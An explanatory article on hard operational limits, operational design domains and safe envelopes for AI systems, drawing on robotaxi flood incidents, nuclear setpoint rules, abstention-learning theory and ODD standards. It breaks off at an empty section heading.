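# Hard operational limits and safe envelopes for AI systems facing unpredictable inputs

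## What hard limits, operational design domains and safe envelopes are

A hard operational limit is a bound on an AI system that applies regardless of the system's output. It may restrict the conditions in which the system runs, the states it may enter or the actions it may take. Developers add such limits because they cannot foresee every input, and because a system that handles ordinary inputs well can fail badly on unusual ones. Reactor operators and aircraft designers worked within fixed bounds long before modern AI, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

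A driverless car in heavy rain illustrates most of the terms. In May 2026, an empty car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove onto a flooded road in Atlanta during a downpour and stopped there for about an hour (Quartz, 2026). Waymo then suspended its service in Atlanta and in Texas, where forecasters expected more storms (Associated Press, *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas*).

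Such a car depends on learned models, which turn inputs, the measurements from its cameras and other sensors, into outputs such as "pedestrian ahead" or a steering angle. Programmers collected many recorded scenes, labelled each with the right answer, and adjusted the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly matched those answers. They did not write rules for recognising a pedestrian. The training distribution is the range of situations the scenes came from and how often each occurred. If flooded streets make up one scene in a hundred thousand, the model has had very little data for learning what a flooded street looks like.

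The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that the data are in effect the specification of a learned component. That specification is always incomplete, because no developer can collect every combination of camera image and laser scan. Rain makes the problem worse by blurring the images, and it can also cause a distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the inputs the model receives on the road.

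### Limits on conditions, states and actions

Waymo's suspension was a limit on conditions, because it ruled out rides in these cities while the storms lasted. *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas* (Small, 2025) reports that the company had already suspended service in San Francisco on Christmas Day 2025 because of a flash flood warning from the National Weather Service. Such a limit takes effect before a car reaches a puddle, so it doesn't depend on how well the car's model can judge the depth of water.

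A limit on state applies to quantities that change as the system acts, such as a car's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead or the pressure in a tank. A speed limiter set to 25 miles per hour caps the car at that speed even if the planning software commands 40. A car that is going too fast can brake and continue its trip, but if rain breaches a limit on conditions, the car can't change the rain and has to get out of it.

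Limits on actions apply to single outputs before they take effect. Suppose a software agent, a program that carries out tasks such as ordering supplies, uses a payment service that blocks any payment above €200 unless a person approves it. This kind of limit is the easiest to enforce exactly, because the amount is in the request and nobody has to measure anything in the outside world. But such a limit can easily be too narrow. Fifty payments of €199 would all pass the check and total €9,950. To prevent this, the payment service has to cap the running total, which is a limit on state.

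Real restrictions often combine conditions and states. SAE International, the engineering body whose definitions the car industry uses, gives the example of a vehicle that may operate only on a particular military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour. Place and daylight are conditions, and speed is a state.

### Why an operational design domain is not a safe envelope

That military-base restriction is an operational design domain, or ODD. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines an ODD as the operating conditions for which a driving automation system or one of its features is specifically designed. These include restrictions on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road.

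A safe envelope is a set of states of the system and its surroundings from which harm can still be avoided. Control engineers usually define it precisely as an invariant set, a set of states that a system never leaves once inside. A system can be inside its operational design domain (ODD) but outside its safe envelope, or the reverse.

A little arithmetic makes this plain. A car moving at speed *v* needs a stopping distance of

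*d = vt + v²/(2a)*

where *t* is the delay before the brakes act and *a* is the deceleration they achieve. Take a speed of 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour), a delay of half a second and, on a dry road, a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. The car needs 12.5 + 44.6 metres, or about 57. On a wet road where the brakes achieve only 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 91. Now put a stationary lorry 70 metres ahead, with no room to swerve. On the dry road the car is inside the safe envelope, and on the wet road, at the same speed and the same distance, it is outside.

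Suppose next that the car's ODD is a four-lane divided motorway in dry conditions only. ASAM, a standards organisation for vehicle development, gives this example for a motorway chauffeur system. If the road is dry and the lorry is 40 metres ahead, the car is within its ODD but will still hit the lorry. Once rain starts, the car is outside its ODD, even if it is travelling at only 5 metres per second with 70 metres clear ahead and can stop in under 6 metres.

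When a car leaves its operational design domain, the developer's evidence of safety no longer covers what the car is doing, although a crash is not necessarily near. The University of York therefore asks developers to demonstrate three things: that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. A good record on dry motorways supports only the first.

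A system's fallback is what it does once it reaches a limit. For driving, SAE International describes the fallback as either a human user taking over the driving, or the user or the system bringing the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The system may have to run outside its ODD for a short time during the fallback, because a car that meets sudden rain on a motorway must still drive through some of it to reach the shoulder.

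A fallback helps only if it ends in a state inside the safe envelope, and stopping does not always do that. The car in Atlanta stopped on a flooded road. Small reported that during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, some driverless cars stopped in the middle of traffic and added to the gridlock.

### What makes a limit hard

Three other things resemble hard limits. A warning threshold is a value that triggers a light or a message, after which the driver or the software may carry on as before. A target is a value the operator wants the system to reach, such as an arrival time, and missing it has consequences but breaks no rule. A rule that developers have trained the model to follow is the easiest of the three to mistake for a hard limit.

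A hard limit has to work even when the model is wrong, so training a model to follow a rule does not create one. If developers penalise a driving model during training each time it enters standing water, it will mostly keep out of standing water. But it has to recognise the water to avoid it, and it is least reliable on inputs unlike its training data, where the rule matters most. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, makes the same distinction in recital 73, which calls, where appropriate, for built-in operational constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself". A recital explains a law's reasoning and does not bind on its own, but this wording is a good short test of whether a limit is hard.

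The textbook chapter *Safety* applies an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to machine learning. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas above a set pressure can make even a thin-walled tank safe. Improving a model's accuracy is like thickening the walls, because errors become rarer but the harm from each remaining error stays the same or grows. The valve, which opens at the set pressure whatever the condition of the walls, corresponds to a control outside the model.

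Some written limits are harder to enforce than others. Enforcing "no driving in fog" requires detecting fog, and the National Academies point out that a detector built on a learned model makes errors of its own, which can also threaten safety. A boundary on a map, which the car checks by satellite positioning, depends much less on learned perception. SAE International leaves some of the judgement about the ODD to the driving system. Its notes allow that conditions such as weather and visible lane markings can change quickly, and that a passing change need not count as leaving the ODD, because the system itself determines when a change calls for the fallback. An ODD in this sense describes the conditions engineers designed for. It becomes a hard limit when something other than the driving model enforces it, as Waymo did when it stopped sending cars out.

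### Safety limits and triggers in nuclear regulation

US nuclear regulators have kept these ideas apart since December 1968. The Code of Federal Regulations, under *Technical specifications* (title 10, section 50.36), distinguishes three terms for reactors:

- A *safety limit* is a bound on an important process variable that protects the physical barriers against a release of radioactivity. If the reactor exceeds it, the operator must shut the reactor down and may not restart without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).
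- A *limiting safety system setting* is the value at which an automatic protective device acts. Where a safety limit exists for the same variable, the operator must choose the setting so that the device corrects the problem before the variable passes the limit.
- A *limiting condition for operation* is the lowest level of equipment function or performance that safe operation requires. When the plant falls below it, the operator must shut down or follow a permitted remedy until the plant meets the condition again.

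The limiting condition for operation most closely resembles the ODD. Operators must set one for, among other things, any operating restriction that their accident analysis assumed as a starting point. The NRC likewise says that the specifications as a whole are meant to keep a plant within the boundaries of its safety analysis. If the analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, the specifications set that as the limit. An ODD similarly records what the developer assumed when arguing that the car was safe.

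The limiting safety system setting is a trigger, the measured value at which protection starts. It has to lie short of the limit for two reasons: the variable goes on moving while the protection takes effect, and the instrument may read wrong. In simplified form, for a variable that is rising towards its limit,

*trigger = limit − (rate of rise × response time) − measurement error*

Suppose a car must never stand in more than 20 centimetres of water. The water rises by 1 centimetre a minute, the car needs five minutes to reach higher ground, and its estimate of depth may be 3 centimetres too low. The car must start to leave when it estimates the depth at 12 centimetres. If the water rises by 3 centimetres a minute instead, that trigger drops to 2 centimetres. A trigger calculated for a slow storm therefore comes too late in a fast one, although the limit is the same. Something similar happened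 in Atlanta. Quartz reported Waymo's account that the roads flooded before the National Weather Service had issued any warning, watch or advisory. Those alerts were among the signals the company relied on.

A state can be within the safety limit but already outside the safe envelope. Water 15 centimetres deep is within the limit, but if it is rising by 3 centimetres a minute and the car needs five minutes to get away, the car will not escape in time.

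The nuclear industry pays close attention to measurement error. The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) endorses an industry standard under which the allowance for each random error must cover that error with 95 per cent probability, at 95 per cent confidence. Drift, the slow change in an instrument's readings between calibrations, is harder to estimate. The NRC gives the example of a sensor with a specified drift of 0.25 per cent of its range per six months, in a plant that calibrates it every 24 months. Adding the drifts for the four six-month periods gives 1 per cent. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which is correct if the four drifts are independent, gives 0.5 per cent. Regulators and industry have discussed which method to use, and the choice changes that part of the margin by a factor of two.

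Some operators have set the trigger in the wrong place. An earlier NRC document describes plants where it was equal to the limit, which left no apparent margin for drift. At others, it was so close to the end of the instrument's range that drift moved it out of range, which would have prevented the automatic shutdown from acting.

Plants often set several triggers in sequence. In the reactors that the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Manual* describes, relief valves open early to keep the pressure below the level that triggers a shutdown. Separate safety valves, which need no outside signal, keep the pressure below 2,750 pounds per square inch, 10 per cent above the design value. The shutdown can be simple. In one design that the NRC documents, the protection system cuts the current to the coils that hold the control rods, and the rods fall into the core under their own weight.

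Even nuclear regulators do not treat shutdown as always safe. The Code of Federal Regulations requires plants that reprocess spent fuel to shut down after exceeding a safety limit, unless shutting down would further reduce the margin of safety.

### Other origins of the terms

The word "envelope" comes from aviation. An aircraft's flight envelope is the combinations of speed, altitude and load at which it can fly safely. If it flies too slowly, the wings stop producing enough lift, and at high speeds or in sharp manoeuvres the forces can damage the structure. On some airliners the flight computers enforce parts of the envelope, so the aircraft stays within its load limit however hard the pilot pulls on the controls.

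The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from road vehicles. SAE International first issued its taxonomy, J3016, in January 2014 and last revised it in April 2021. The document imposes no requirements, but lawmakers have adopted its vocabulary. For example, a 2026 European Commission amendment to the EU's vehicle-approval rules defines automated valet parking as parking within an ODD.

The term has also spread beyond cars. *Autonomous Systems on a Leash*, from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, rewords SAE International's definition to cover any AI system and applies it to trains, ships and warehouse robots. For a mobile robot, the ODD might require that no people be in the work area. Fraunhofer extends the term because systems meet more unexpected situations in more open environments. Driverless underground trains and robots in safety cages are highly automated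 because their surroundings are so restricted.

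## Why unpredictable inputs lead developers to impose limits

The inputs to an AI system can cause trouble in at least five ways.

Fog, glare and low light change how even a familiar object, such as a road sign, looks to a camera. The National Academies compare photographs of stop signs in ordinary and in harsh conditions, and note that a system trained on the ordinary ones would have trouble recognising the others.

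An input may contain something that was absent from the system's training data. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system that learned to find abnormalities in lung scans made before 2019 and may therefore miss the signs of COVID-19.

A fault may corrupt data as it passes from the sensor to the model. The result can resemble the "glitched" pictures that Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) made to test vision models in *LAION-C*. These pictures have misplaced segments, shifted colours and horizontal lines across the whole image.

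An attacker may choose the input. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) mentions small stickers on traffic signs that fool self-driving cars. Attacks can also be crude. Goldwasser and colleagues describe spammers who lay a large coloured rectangle over an explicit image to get it past a filter. An attack on a software agent may be a single sentence on a web page.

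Finally, conditions may change faster than the system can respond. A car travelling at 90 kilometres per hour needs about 57 metres to stop on a dry road. If it enters a fog bank where its sensors reach only 40 metres, it will hit a stationary lorry in its lane even if it recognises the fog and the lorry immediately.

### The argument that a limit is necessary

Developers who forbid a system to operate in some conditions usually rely on an argument with four premises:

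1. Evidence about a learned model covers only the conditions that developers sampled.
2. Developers cannot sample some conditions of use enough before release.
3. Errors in those conditions can cause unacceptable harm.
4. No other safeguard would catch those errors.

It follows that the learned model's output must not take effect in those conditions, although the fallback still has to act. The argument needs all four premises, so if a developer can refute one of them for a particular system, the argument no longer justifies the limit for that system, though other reasons might.

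### Evidence covers only the conditions that developers sampled

Developers estimate a model's error rate by running it on a sample of inputs. If the sample for a driving model contains no night scenes, the estimate doesn't directly measure how the model performs at night.

*Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) proves that no method can be sure of learning something useful for a new environment without some information about it. Training data don't determine the right label for an input outside the range they cover. If a model labels such an input "safe", one can always describe an environment that fits all the training data but where the right label is "dangerous".

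Unlabelled recordings from the new environment are of limited help. Some training methods use them to make the old and new inputs look alike inside the model, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this cannot create labels where the training data have none. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes cases in which the correct labels stay the same and the two sets of inputs are close by a standard measure, yet a learning method can still, with high probability, have a higher error than the one half expected from tossing a coin.

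The best objection is that these are worst cases, and that large models do well in practice on inputs they were not trained on. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Li and colleagues, who devised six artificial distortions that are very rare even in huge collections of web images, then tested how well 58 vision models and 19 people could sort the distorted pictures into 16 categories. The best model did far better than the best person on three distortions and about as well on the other three. A few years earlier, people had done much better than models. The newest models tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024, and current ones probably do better.

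But the same experiments show how hard it is to predict where a model will fail. One large model trained on web images was right on 99.8 per cent of undistorted pictures. Its accuracy on distorted pictures could not be predicted from that score: it was 88.2 per cent when the researchers varied the brightness in a checkerboard pattern, and 24.6 per cent when they pasted patches of other images over the picture. After further training on the distortions, its accuracy on the patched pictures rose to 67.4 per cent, so many of the pictures it had got wrong still contained enough information to classify them.

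Li and colleagues also compared which pictures people and models got wrong. Agreement ranged from 0 to 0.4, on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means the same mistakes. The scenes that look difficult to an engineer are therefore a poor guide to the ones a model will get wrong.

High scores on older robustness tests may also be misleading. These tests used blur, noise and similar image damage, which was new to models trained on small, tidy collections. Web images often contain such damage, so a model trained on them may score well only because it has seen similar pictures before.

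In other branches of engineering, theory lets engineers use test results to predict untested cases. An engineer who has tested a steel beam can calculate how a longer one will bend. Formal methods can do something similar for learned models, but only for narrow kinds of change to the input, and the National Academies report that these methods do not scale to large neural networks. Good generalisation is a reason to expect fewer errors in new conditions, but it does not yet provide a bound on the number of errors.

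### Developers cannot sample every condition enough

How much testing would be enough? Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles without a failure, the miles are independent, and the true failure rate is *p* per mile. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n*

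A fleet must drive about 300 million miles without a failure to show that its failure rate is below one per 100 million miles. A single failure raises the requirement to about 474 million miles. If 1,000 cars each cover 100,000 miles a year, they would need three years to drive 300 million miles.

A condition such as heavy rain at night on an unlit road might account for one in every thousand miles the cars drive. To get equal evidence about that condition alone, the fleet would need to drive 300 million miles in it, and so 300 billion miles in total. That would take the same 1,000 cars 3,000 years.

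The first 300 million miles include rain in its normal proportion, so they bound the average failure rate without equal evidence about every condition, but only while that proportion stays the same. Suppose the car fails once per 200,000 miles in the rain and once per 200 million miles elsewhere. If one mile in a thousand is in the rain, the overall rate is almost exactly one failure per 100 million miles, and about half the failures happen in the rain. In a wet month when one mile in ten is in the rain, the same car with the same software fails about once per 2 million miles, or about fifty times as often.

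This pattern is common in learned models because training usually minimises average error, which favours common cases over rare ones. The National Academies describe how medical imaging systems trained at a university hospital have problems at hospitals with a different mix of patients, such as veterans or people from rural areas.

Developers can justify lifting a limit by testing the system in the conditions it rules out, for example by spraying water on a test track or simulating a storm ten million times. This works well for conditions they can name and reproduce. But simulated images differ from real ones, which is itself a distribution shift, and engineers can only stage what they have thought of. The National Academies describe collecting unfamiliar inputs for testing as a paradox, because developers will usually want to train on those inputs, and then they are no longer unfamiliar.

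The 3/*n* rule also fails against an attacker. It assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs, but an attacker who has found one input that fools the model can present it every time.

### Errors can cause unacceptable harm

Whether harm is unacceptable depends partly on the risk target that a developer or regulator sets, and partly on what happens if the system refuses to act. A refusal can make a patient wait longer for a result or leave a stationary car blocking a junction. A developer who counts only the harm from errors may therefore impose too many limits.

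Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, deal with this by assigning a penalty of 1 to a wrong prediction and a penalty of *α* to abstaining, which means giving no prediction. Abstaining then has the lower expected penalty whenever the chance of an error is greater than *α*. If a wrong diagnosis does 100 times as much harm as a referral to a doctor, *α* is 0.01, and the system should refer every case where its chance of being wrong is above 1 per cent.

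The third premise therefore holds when errors do much more harm than refusals. In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, Yu and Blanchard (2026) consider this often true of medical diagnosis and autonomous driving. But the comparison also requires an estimate of the chance of error, and no reliable estimate exists for conditions that nobody has sampled. Developers who impose a limit in such conditions are deciding to treat an unknown chance of error as too high.

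Refusals may also fall unevenly, because a system that abstains on unfamiliar inputs will abstain more often on groups of people who are rare in its training data. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using their own method in such cases, such as commercial software that guesses gender from photographs and is highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces. They argue that developers would do better to collect more varied data, or sometimes not to use machine learning at all.

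### Other safeguards do not catch enough of the errors

An alternative to a fixed limit is a run-time monitor, a separate check that can reject the model's inputs or outputs during operation. If a monitor caught every error, the model could run anywhere. Two quantities measure how far a real monitor falls short: the residual hazard, which is the share of cases in which the model is wrong and the monitor accepts its output, and the availability cost, which is the share in which the model is right and the monitor rejects its output.

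Even an ideal monitor usually rejects some right predictions and lets through some wrong ones. In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to find the best rule. The monitor should compare how likely an input is among those the model gets right with how likely it is among those the model gets wrong, and reject it if the ratio of the first to the second falls below a threshold. No other rule that rejects as many right predictions lets through fewer wrong ones. But if some inputs are common in both groups, even this rule lets some errors through. The true ratio is also unknown, so Heng and Soh approximate it, partly from the inputs the model got right and wrong during training.

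A monitor can also miss an unfamiliar input because the model doesn't represent what makes it unusual. The National Academies call deep learning systems "lazy" because they learn to represent only what the training task requires. Suppose the vehicles in the training data differed in shape and size, and the model learned to represent only those features. A vehicle that is unusual in some other way may then produce ordinary internal values, and a monitor that relies on those values would miss it. Developers cannot fully check for this in advance, because they can test the monitor only on the kinds of unfamiliar input they know about, and later inputs may differ.

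A more promising alternative is for the system to act cautiously when it is uncertain. The National Academies suggest that if a car's vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down and move closer until the system can. This is often better than refusing to drive at all, but it works only if the system detects its own uncertainty, and a model can be highly confident when it is wrong.

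The fourth premise, that no other safeguard would catch the errors, is too strong, because monitors and cautious driving catch many of them. The weaker claim that too many errors would remain is enough for the argument, and developers rarely have the evidence to deny it for unfamiliar inputs.

### A theorem about learning with abstention

Goldwasser and colleagues treated part of this argument mathematically, asking what a learning algorithm can guarantee if the test inputs may be anything.

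In their setting, the algorithm receives *n* examples whose inputs come from a distribution *P*. An unknown function *f*, from a known class of functions *C*, gives each input its correct label, 0 or 1. The test inputs come from any other distribution *Q*, or from an attacker who knows the training data, the trained model and the algorithm. The algorithm receives the test inputs without their labels and must return a classifier *h* and a set *S* of inputs that it accepts. It abstains on everything outside *S*. The researchers call the version with two distributions PQ learning.

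The algorithm must be able to abstain because the training data may provide no information about some inputs. In the extreme case, *P* produces the same input every time, so the algorithm learns one label and can only guess the labels of all other inputs.

It is less obvious why the algorithm needs to see the test inputs. Suppose an attacker finds one ordinary-looking input that *h* gets wrong and fills the test set with copies of it. If the algorithm fixed *S* before seeing the test set, it had no reason to exclude that input, so it gets almost every test case wrong. Each copy looks normal on its own, so the algorithm has to see the test set to notice the repetition.

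In a simple case, the inputs are numbers, and the label is 1 inside some unknown interval and 0 outside it. If all the training examples are labelled 0, the interval, unless it is empty, must lie in a gap between neighbouring examples or beyond the outermost ones. The algorithm counts the test inputs in each gap, rejects the inputs in any gap that holds more than *k* of them, and predicts 0 for the rest. Since the whole interval lies in a single gap, the algorithm makes at most *k* errors, whatever the attacker does.

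The general algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to other classes of functions:

1. Train a classifier *h* that agrees with all the training labels.
2. Search *C* for another function that also agrees with all the training labels but disagrees with *h* on as many of the accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a fraction *ε* of the test inputs, reject every input on which they disagree and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

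The errors are few because *f* is one of the functions in the search, so the algorithm would not have stopped if *h* were still wrong on more than a fraction *ε* of the test inputs after the rejections. The algorithm rejects few ordinary inputs because every alternative agrees with *h* on the training examples, so it never rejects those, and new inputs from *P* resemble them. Each round also removes more than a fraction *ε* of the test inputs, so mistaken rejections can occur in at most 1/*ε* rounds.

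The guarantee depends on the VC dimension *d* of the class, a measure of how flexible its functions are. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the functions can label in every possible way. For intervals it is 2, because an interval can pick out any subset of two points, but it cannot include the outer two of three points and leave out the middle one. With *n* training examples and *n* test inputs, the share of test inputs that the algorithm accepts and gets wrong is at most *ε*. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the share of ordinary inputs it rejects is at most

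*(1/n) × [(2d/ε) × log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)]*

For intervals, with a million training examples and a *δ* of 1 per cent, an algorithm that allows an error rate of 1 per cent rejects at most about 0.8 per cent of ordinary inputs. If it allows only 0.1 per cent, the bound on rejections rises to about 8.4 per cent. The allowed error rate is the residual hazard, and the bound on rejections is an upper limit on the loss of availability for ordinary inputs, so a developer can use the formula to calculate how much lowering one raises the other.

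There is no fixed bound on how many of the unusual inputs the algorithm rejects, and there should not be, because rejecting the whole test set may be right if it has nothing in common with the training data. The share of inputs from *Q* that the algorithm rejects is at most the share it rejects from *P* plus the statistical distance between the two distributions, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

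The researchers tried a simple version on handwriting, using models trained on eight lower-case letters. In one test, they took one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 nearly identical copies of it. SelectiveNet, an existing method that decides what to reject without seeing the test set, had an error rate of 77 per cent. When the unfamiliar inputs were capital letters instead, its error rate was 0.8 per cent. The new method kept both errors and needless rejections low in each test.

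These guarantees are far too weak to certify a car. Even for intervals, the formula requires about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ training examples to push both the error and rejection rates below one in 100 million. Better analysis cannot help much, because Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that for some classes no algorithm can keep the sum of the two rates below a constant times √(*d*/*n*). The error shrinks much faster, roughly as *d*/*n*, if training and test inputs come from the same distribution.

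The theorem also rests on four assumptions. First, the correct labels must not change between training and use, as they would if a new law redefined which images are illegal. Second, some function in *C* must be exactly right. If the best one is wrong on 1 per cent of both training and test inputs, no algorithm can guarantee that errors and rejections are both below about 3.5 per cent. Third, the algorithm needs a subroutine that finds the best-fitting function in *C*, which can take an impractical amount of computing even for simple classes. Fourth, it needs a batch of test inputs before it decides which to reject. A hospital can review a week of scans together, but a car has to decide whether to brake as images arrive.

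### What later work relaxed

Much of the later research removes the need for a batch. In the model of *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023), inputs arrive one at a time, an attacker can insert any number of inputs, and the algorithm learns the correct label after each round. The algorithm is penalized for mistakes and for abstaining on ordinary inputs, but not for abstaining on the attacker's inputs.

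How well a system that can abstain performs depends heavily on whether it knows the distribution of ordinary inputs. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for when the distribution is known. Over ten billion inputs, with a VC dimension of 1, the algorithm makes at most 80 mistakes and on average abstains needlessly no more than twice. Yu and Blanchard show that if the distribution is unknown, then for some classes of the same dimension, every algorithm faces an attack that causes on average at least 3,125 mistakes or at least 50,000 needless abstentions. Real driving is much messier than this model, but the gap between these results is a good reason for developers to describe a system's normal conditions as exactly as they can.

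Other work reduces the amount of computing. In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) found the first efficient algorithms for several basic classes of functions, but they assumed that the training inputs follow a standard distribution such as the bell curve. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, extended this to more complex classes and bounded the errors when no function fits both the training and the test labels perfectly. Some such assumption about the training inputs seems unavoidable. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) considered a task that looks easier, in which the algorithm may reject the whole test set at once. They proved that without assumptions about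 the training inputs, this is as hard as judging inputs one by one, which researchers believe is intractable even for rules that split the inputs with a flat boundary. For those rules, the task becomes tractable if the algorithm can request the correct labels of inputs it chooses before it sees the test set.

The 2020 theorem concerns single predictions. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends it to systems such as cars, which make a long series of decisions that each affect the next. In the paper's example, a car that learned to drive only on dry, sunny roads meets a blizzard. The method compares the car's driving policy with a small set of alternatives that fit the same training data equally well, and it stops the car as soon as one of them would act differently.

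Two features of this result limit its use on real roads. The method needs recordings of an expert driving in the new conditions, though not the expert's steering and braking commands, so someone must already have driven in those conditions, such as a blizzard. The theorem also assumes that penalties end when the car stops, so it does not cover what happens to a car that stops in a live lane or in rising water.

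### When no limit is needed

Sometimes developers can test every possible input. Suppose a model controls a valve from three sensor readings, each with 256 possible values. There are about 16.8 million combinations, and a computer that tests 10,000 a second can test them all in 28 minutes. If all the outputs are acceptable, developers know that the model responds acceptably to every possible set of readings. This can't be done for images, because even a greyscale picture with 28 pixels on each side has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible versions. Even for the valve, the test covers only the model's response to the readings, and a broken sensor can still report 20 degrees when the tank is at 90.

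A looser version of this case is a system whose conditions of use are well represented in its training data. Kalai and Kanade note that a model need not abstain if there is a fixed limit on how many times more common any input can be in use than in training. If the limit is five times, a model that is wrong on 0.1 per cent of training-type inputs is wrong on at most 0.5 per cent in use. A sorting machine in a closed factory may meet this condition, but a system that faces attackers does not, because they can make a rare input as common as they like.

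Limits are also unnecessary if errors do little harm and are easy to undo. A program that suggests songs or spelling corrections can safely guess at unfamiliar inputs, because the user sees the suggestion and can ignore it. But advice is reversible only if someone can reject it. If a program wrongly marks a lung scan as normal and no doctor checks it, the patient goes home untreated.

In the last case, a later check catches every error before it does damage. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of speculative execution, in which a processor predicts which way a program will branch and starts work on that branch before evaluating the condition. If the prediction turns out to be wrong, the processor discards the work and loses only a little time. It can therefore predict on any input, however strange, and the program's results will still be correct.

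Such a check has to cover every kind of harm, including those its designers didn't foresee. In 2018, security researchers disclosed Spectre, a group of attacks that exploit speculative execution. Processors discarded the work from their wrong predictions, but that work left traces in their memory caches, which attackers could use to read passwords and other secrets.

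## How an operational design domain is specified

A developer who limits the conditions in which a system runs has to write those conditions down precisely. "Good weather on main roads" is too vague, because two engineers could disagree about whether a drizzly afternoon qualifies, and a computer could not apply it at all. Engineers therefore list hazards, choose the attributes of the surroundings that affect them, and give each attribute a measurable range. They then rule out dangerous combinations of values, decide how to treat conditions that nobody listed, define what happens at the boundary, and link each range to tests.

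### The ODD, the target domain and the current domain

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) distinguishes the ODD from two other sets of conditions. The target operational domain covers the conditions in which the operator expects to run the system, and the current operational domain covers the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. The ODD describes the conditions the system is designed for, so it does not change when rain starts or when the operator opens in a new city.

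Suppose a company wants to run robotaxis in Atlanta all year. Its target domain includes the city's cloudbursts and flooded underpasses. If the cars' ODD ends at light rain, the company needs another plan for heavier rain, such as suspending the service. Each car also has to compare its current domain with its ODD as it drives.

ISO is inconsistent about how the target domain and the ODD relate. In one passage it says the target domain will often be larger than the ODD, and in another that the ODD can generally be expected to contain the target domain. A buyer would want the ODD to contain the target domain, but what happened in Atlanta is closer to the first case.

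People in the industry also confuse the ODD with related concepts. Andreas Richter, an engineering program manager at Volkswagen, told a 2026 seminar that companies are not always clear about the terms "ODD", "taxonomy", "service area" and "scenario", according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. A service area is only a place. A scenario adds behaviour. For example, a wet two-lane road with cyclists can be part of an ODD, while a cyclist swerving round a puddle in front of the car is a scenario. In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, Shakeri (2024) attributes many of the misunderstandings to ambiguous definitions and proposes formal ones.

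### The main documents and their current editions

Most of the other documents build on the definition in SAE International's J3016. The April 2021 edition is still current in early December 2026, though a successor seems close. The agenda for a UN working group meeting from 7 to 11 December, posted on the vehicle regulation tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, includes "SAE J3016-2026" as a topic.

J3016 defines the term ODD but does not give a detailed list of attributes for specifying one. BSI, the British standards body, published such a list in 2020 as PAS 1883, and ISO drew on it for the 2023 standard. BSI (2025) turned PAS 1883 into a guide to applying the ISO standard and removed the parts that ISO had superseded.

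The ISO standard sorts ODD attributes into three groups. Scenery covers whatever stays in place, such as roads, junctions and signs. Environmental conditions are weather, light, particles in the air and radio connectivity. Dynamic elements are the traffic and the vehicle itself. The standard is mainly for vehicles that drive themselves only within limits, since a vehicle that could drive itself anywhere would have an unlimited ODD.

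ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD, its software-readable format for ODDs, on 3 April 2025. Engineers can write the ODD in a spreadsheet or in YAML, a plain-text format, and convert one into the other. They can also write it in ASAM's language for test scenarios, which makes it easier to check whether a test lies inside the ODD.

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adapted SAE International's definition of an ODD to machine learning. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) quotes EASA's wording, which refers to the conditions under which "a given AI/ML constituent" is designed to function. A constituent is one part of a larger system, so a runway detector can have a much narrower ODD than the aircraft that carries it.

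For rail, the German specification DIN DKE SPEC 99004 (2025) defines an operational design domain (ODD) as an operational domain in which a given AI system, or a feature of it, is specifically designed to function. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, who work for the train maker Alstom, describe the specification and argue that every use of AI would benefit from an ODD. They give the example of a model that looks for defects in photographs of welds. For its ODD, welding experts limited the brightness of the image and allowed the part to be rotated by up to 30 degrees either way and shifted by up to 5 millimetres.

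China's national standard, GB/T 45312-2025, uses the term "operational design condition". In ISO's usage, this means the ODD plus conditions inside the vehicle, which could include a dirty sensor or a worn tyre. The OpenODC project follows the Chinese standard. Its *Open Platform for Automated Driving Operational Design Conditions* says that each carmaker declares these conditions in its own format, so regulators cannot compare them directly.

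### From hazards to attributes

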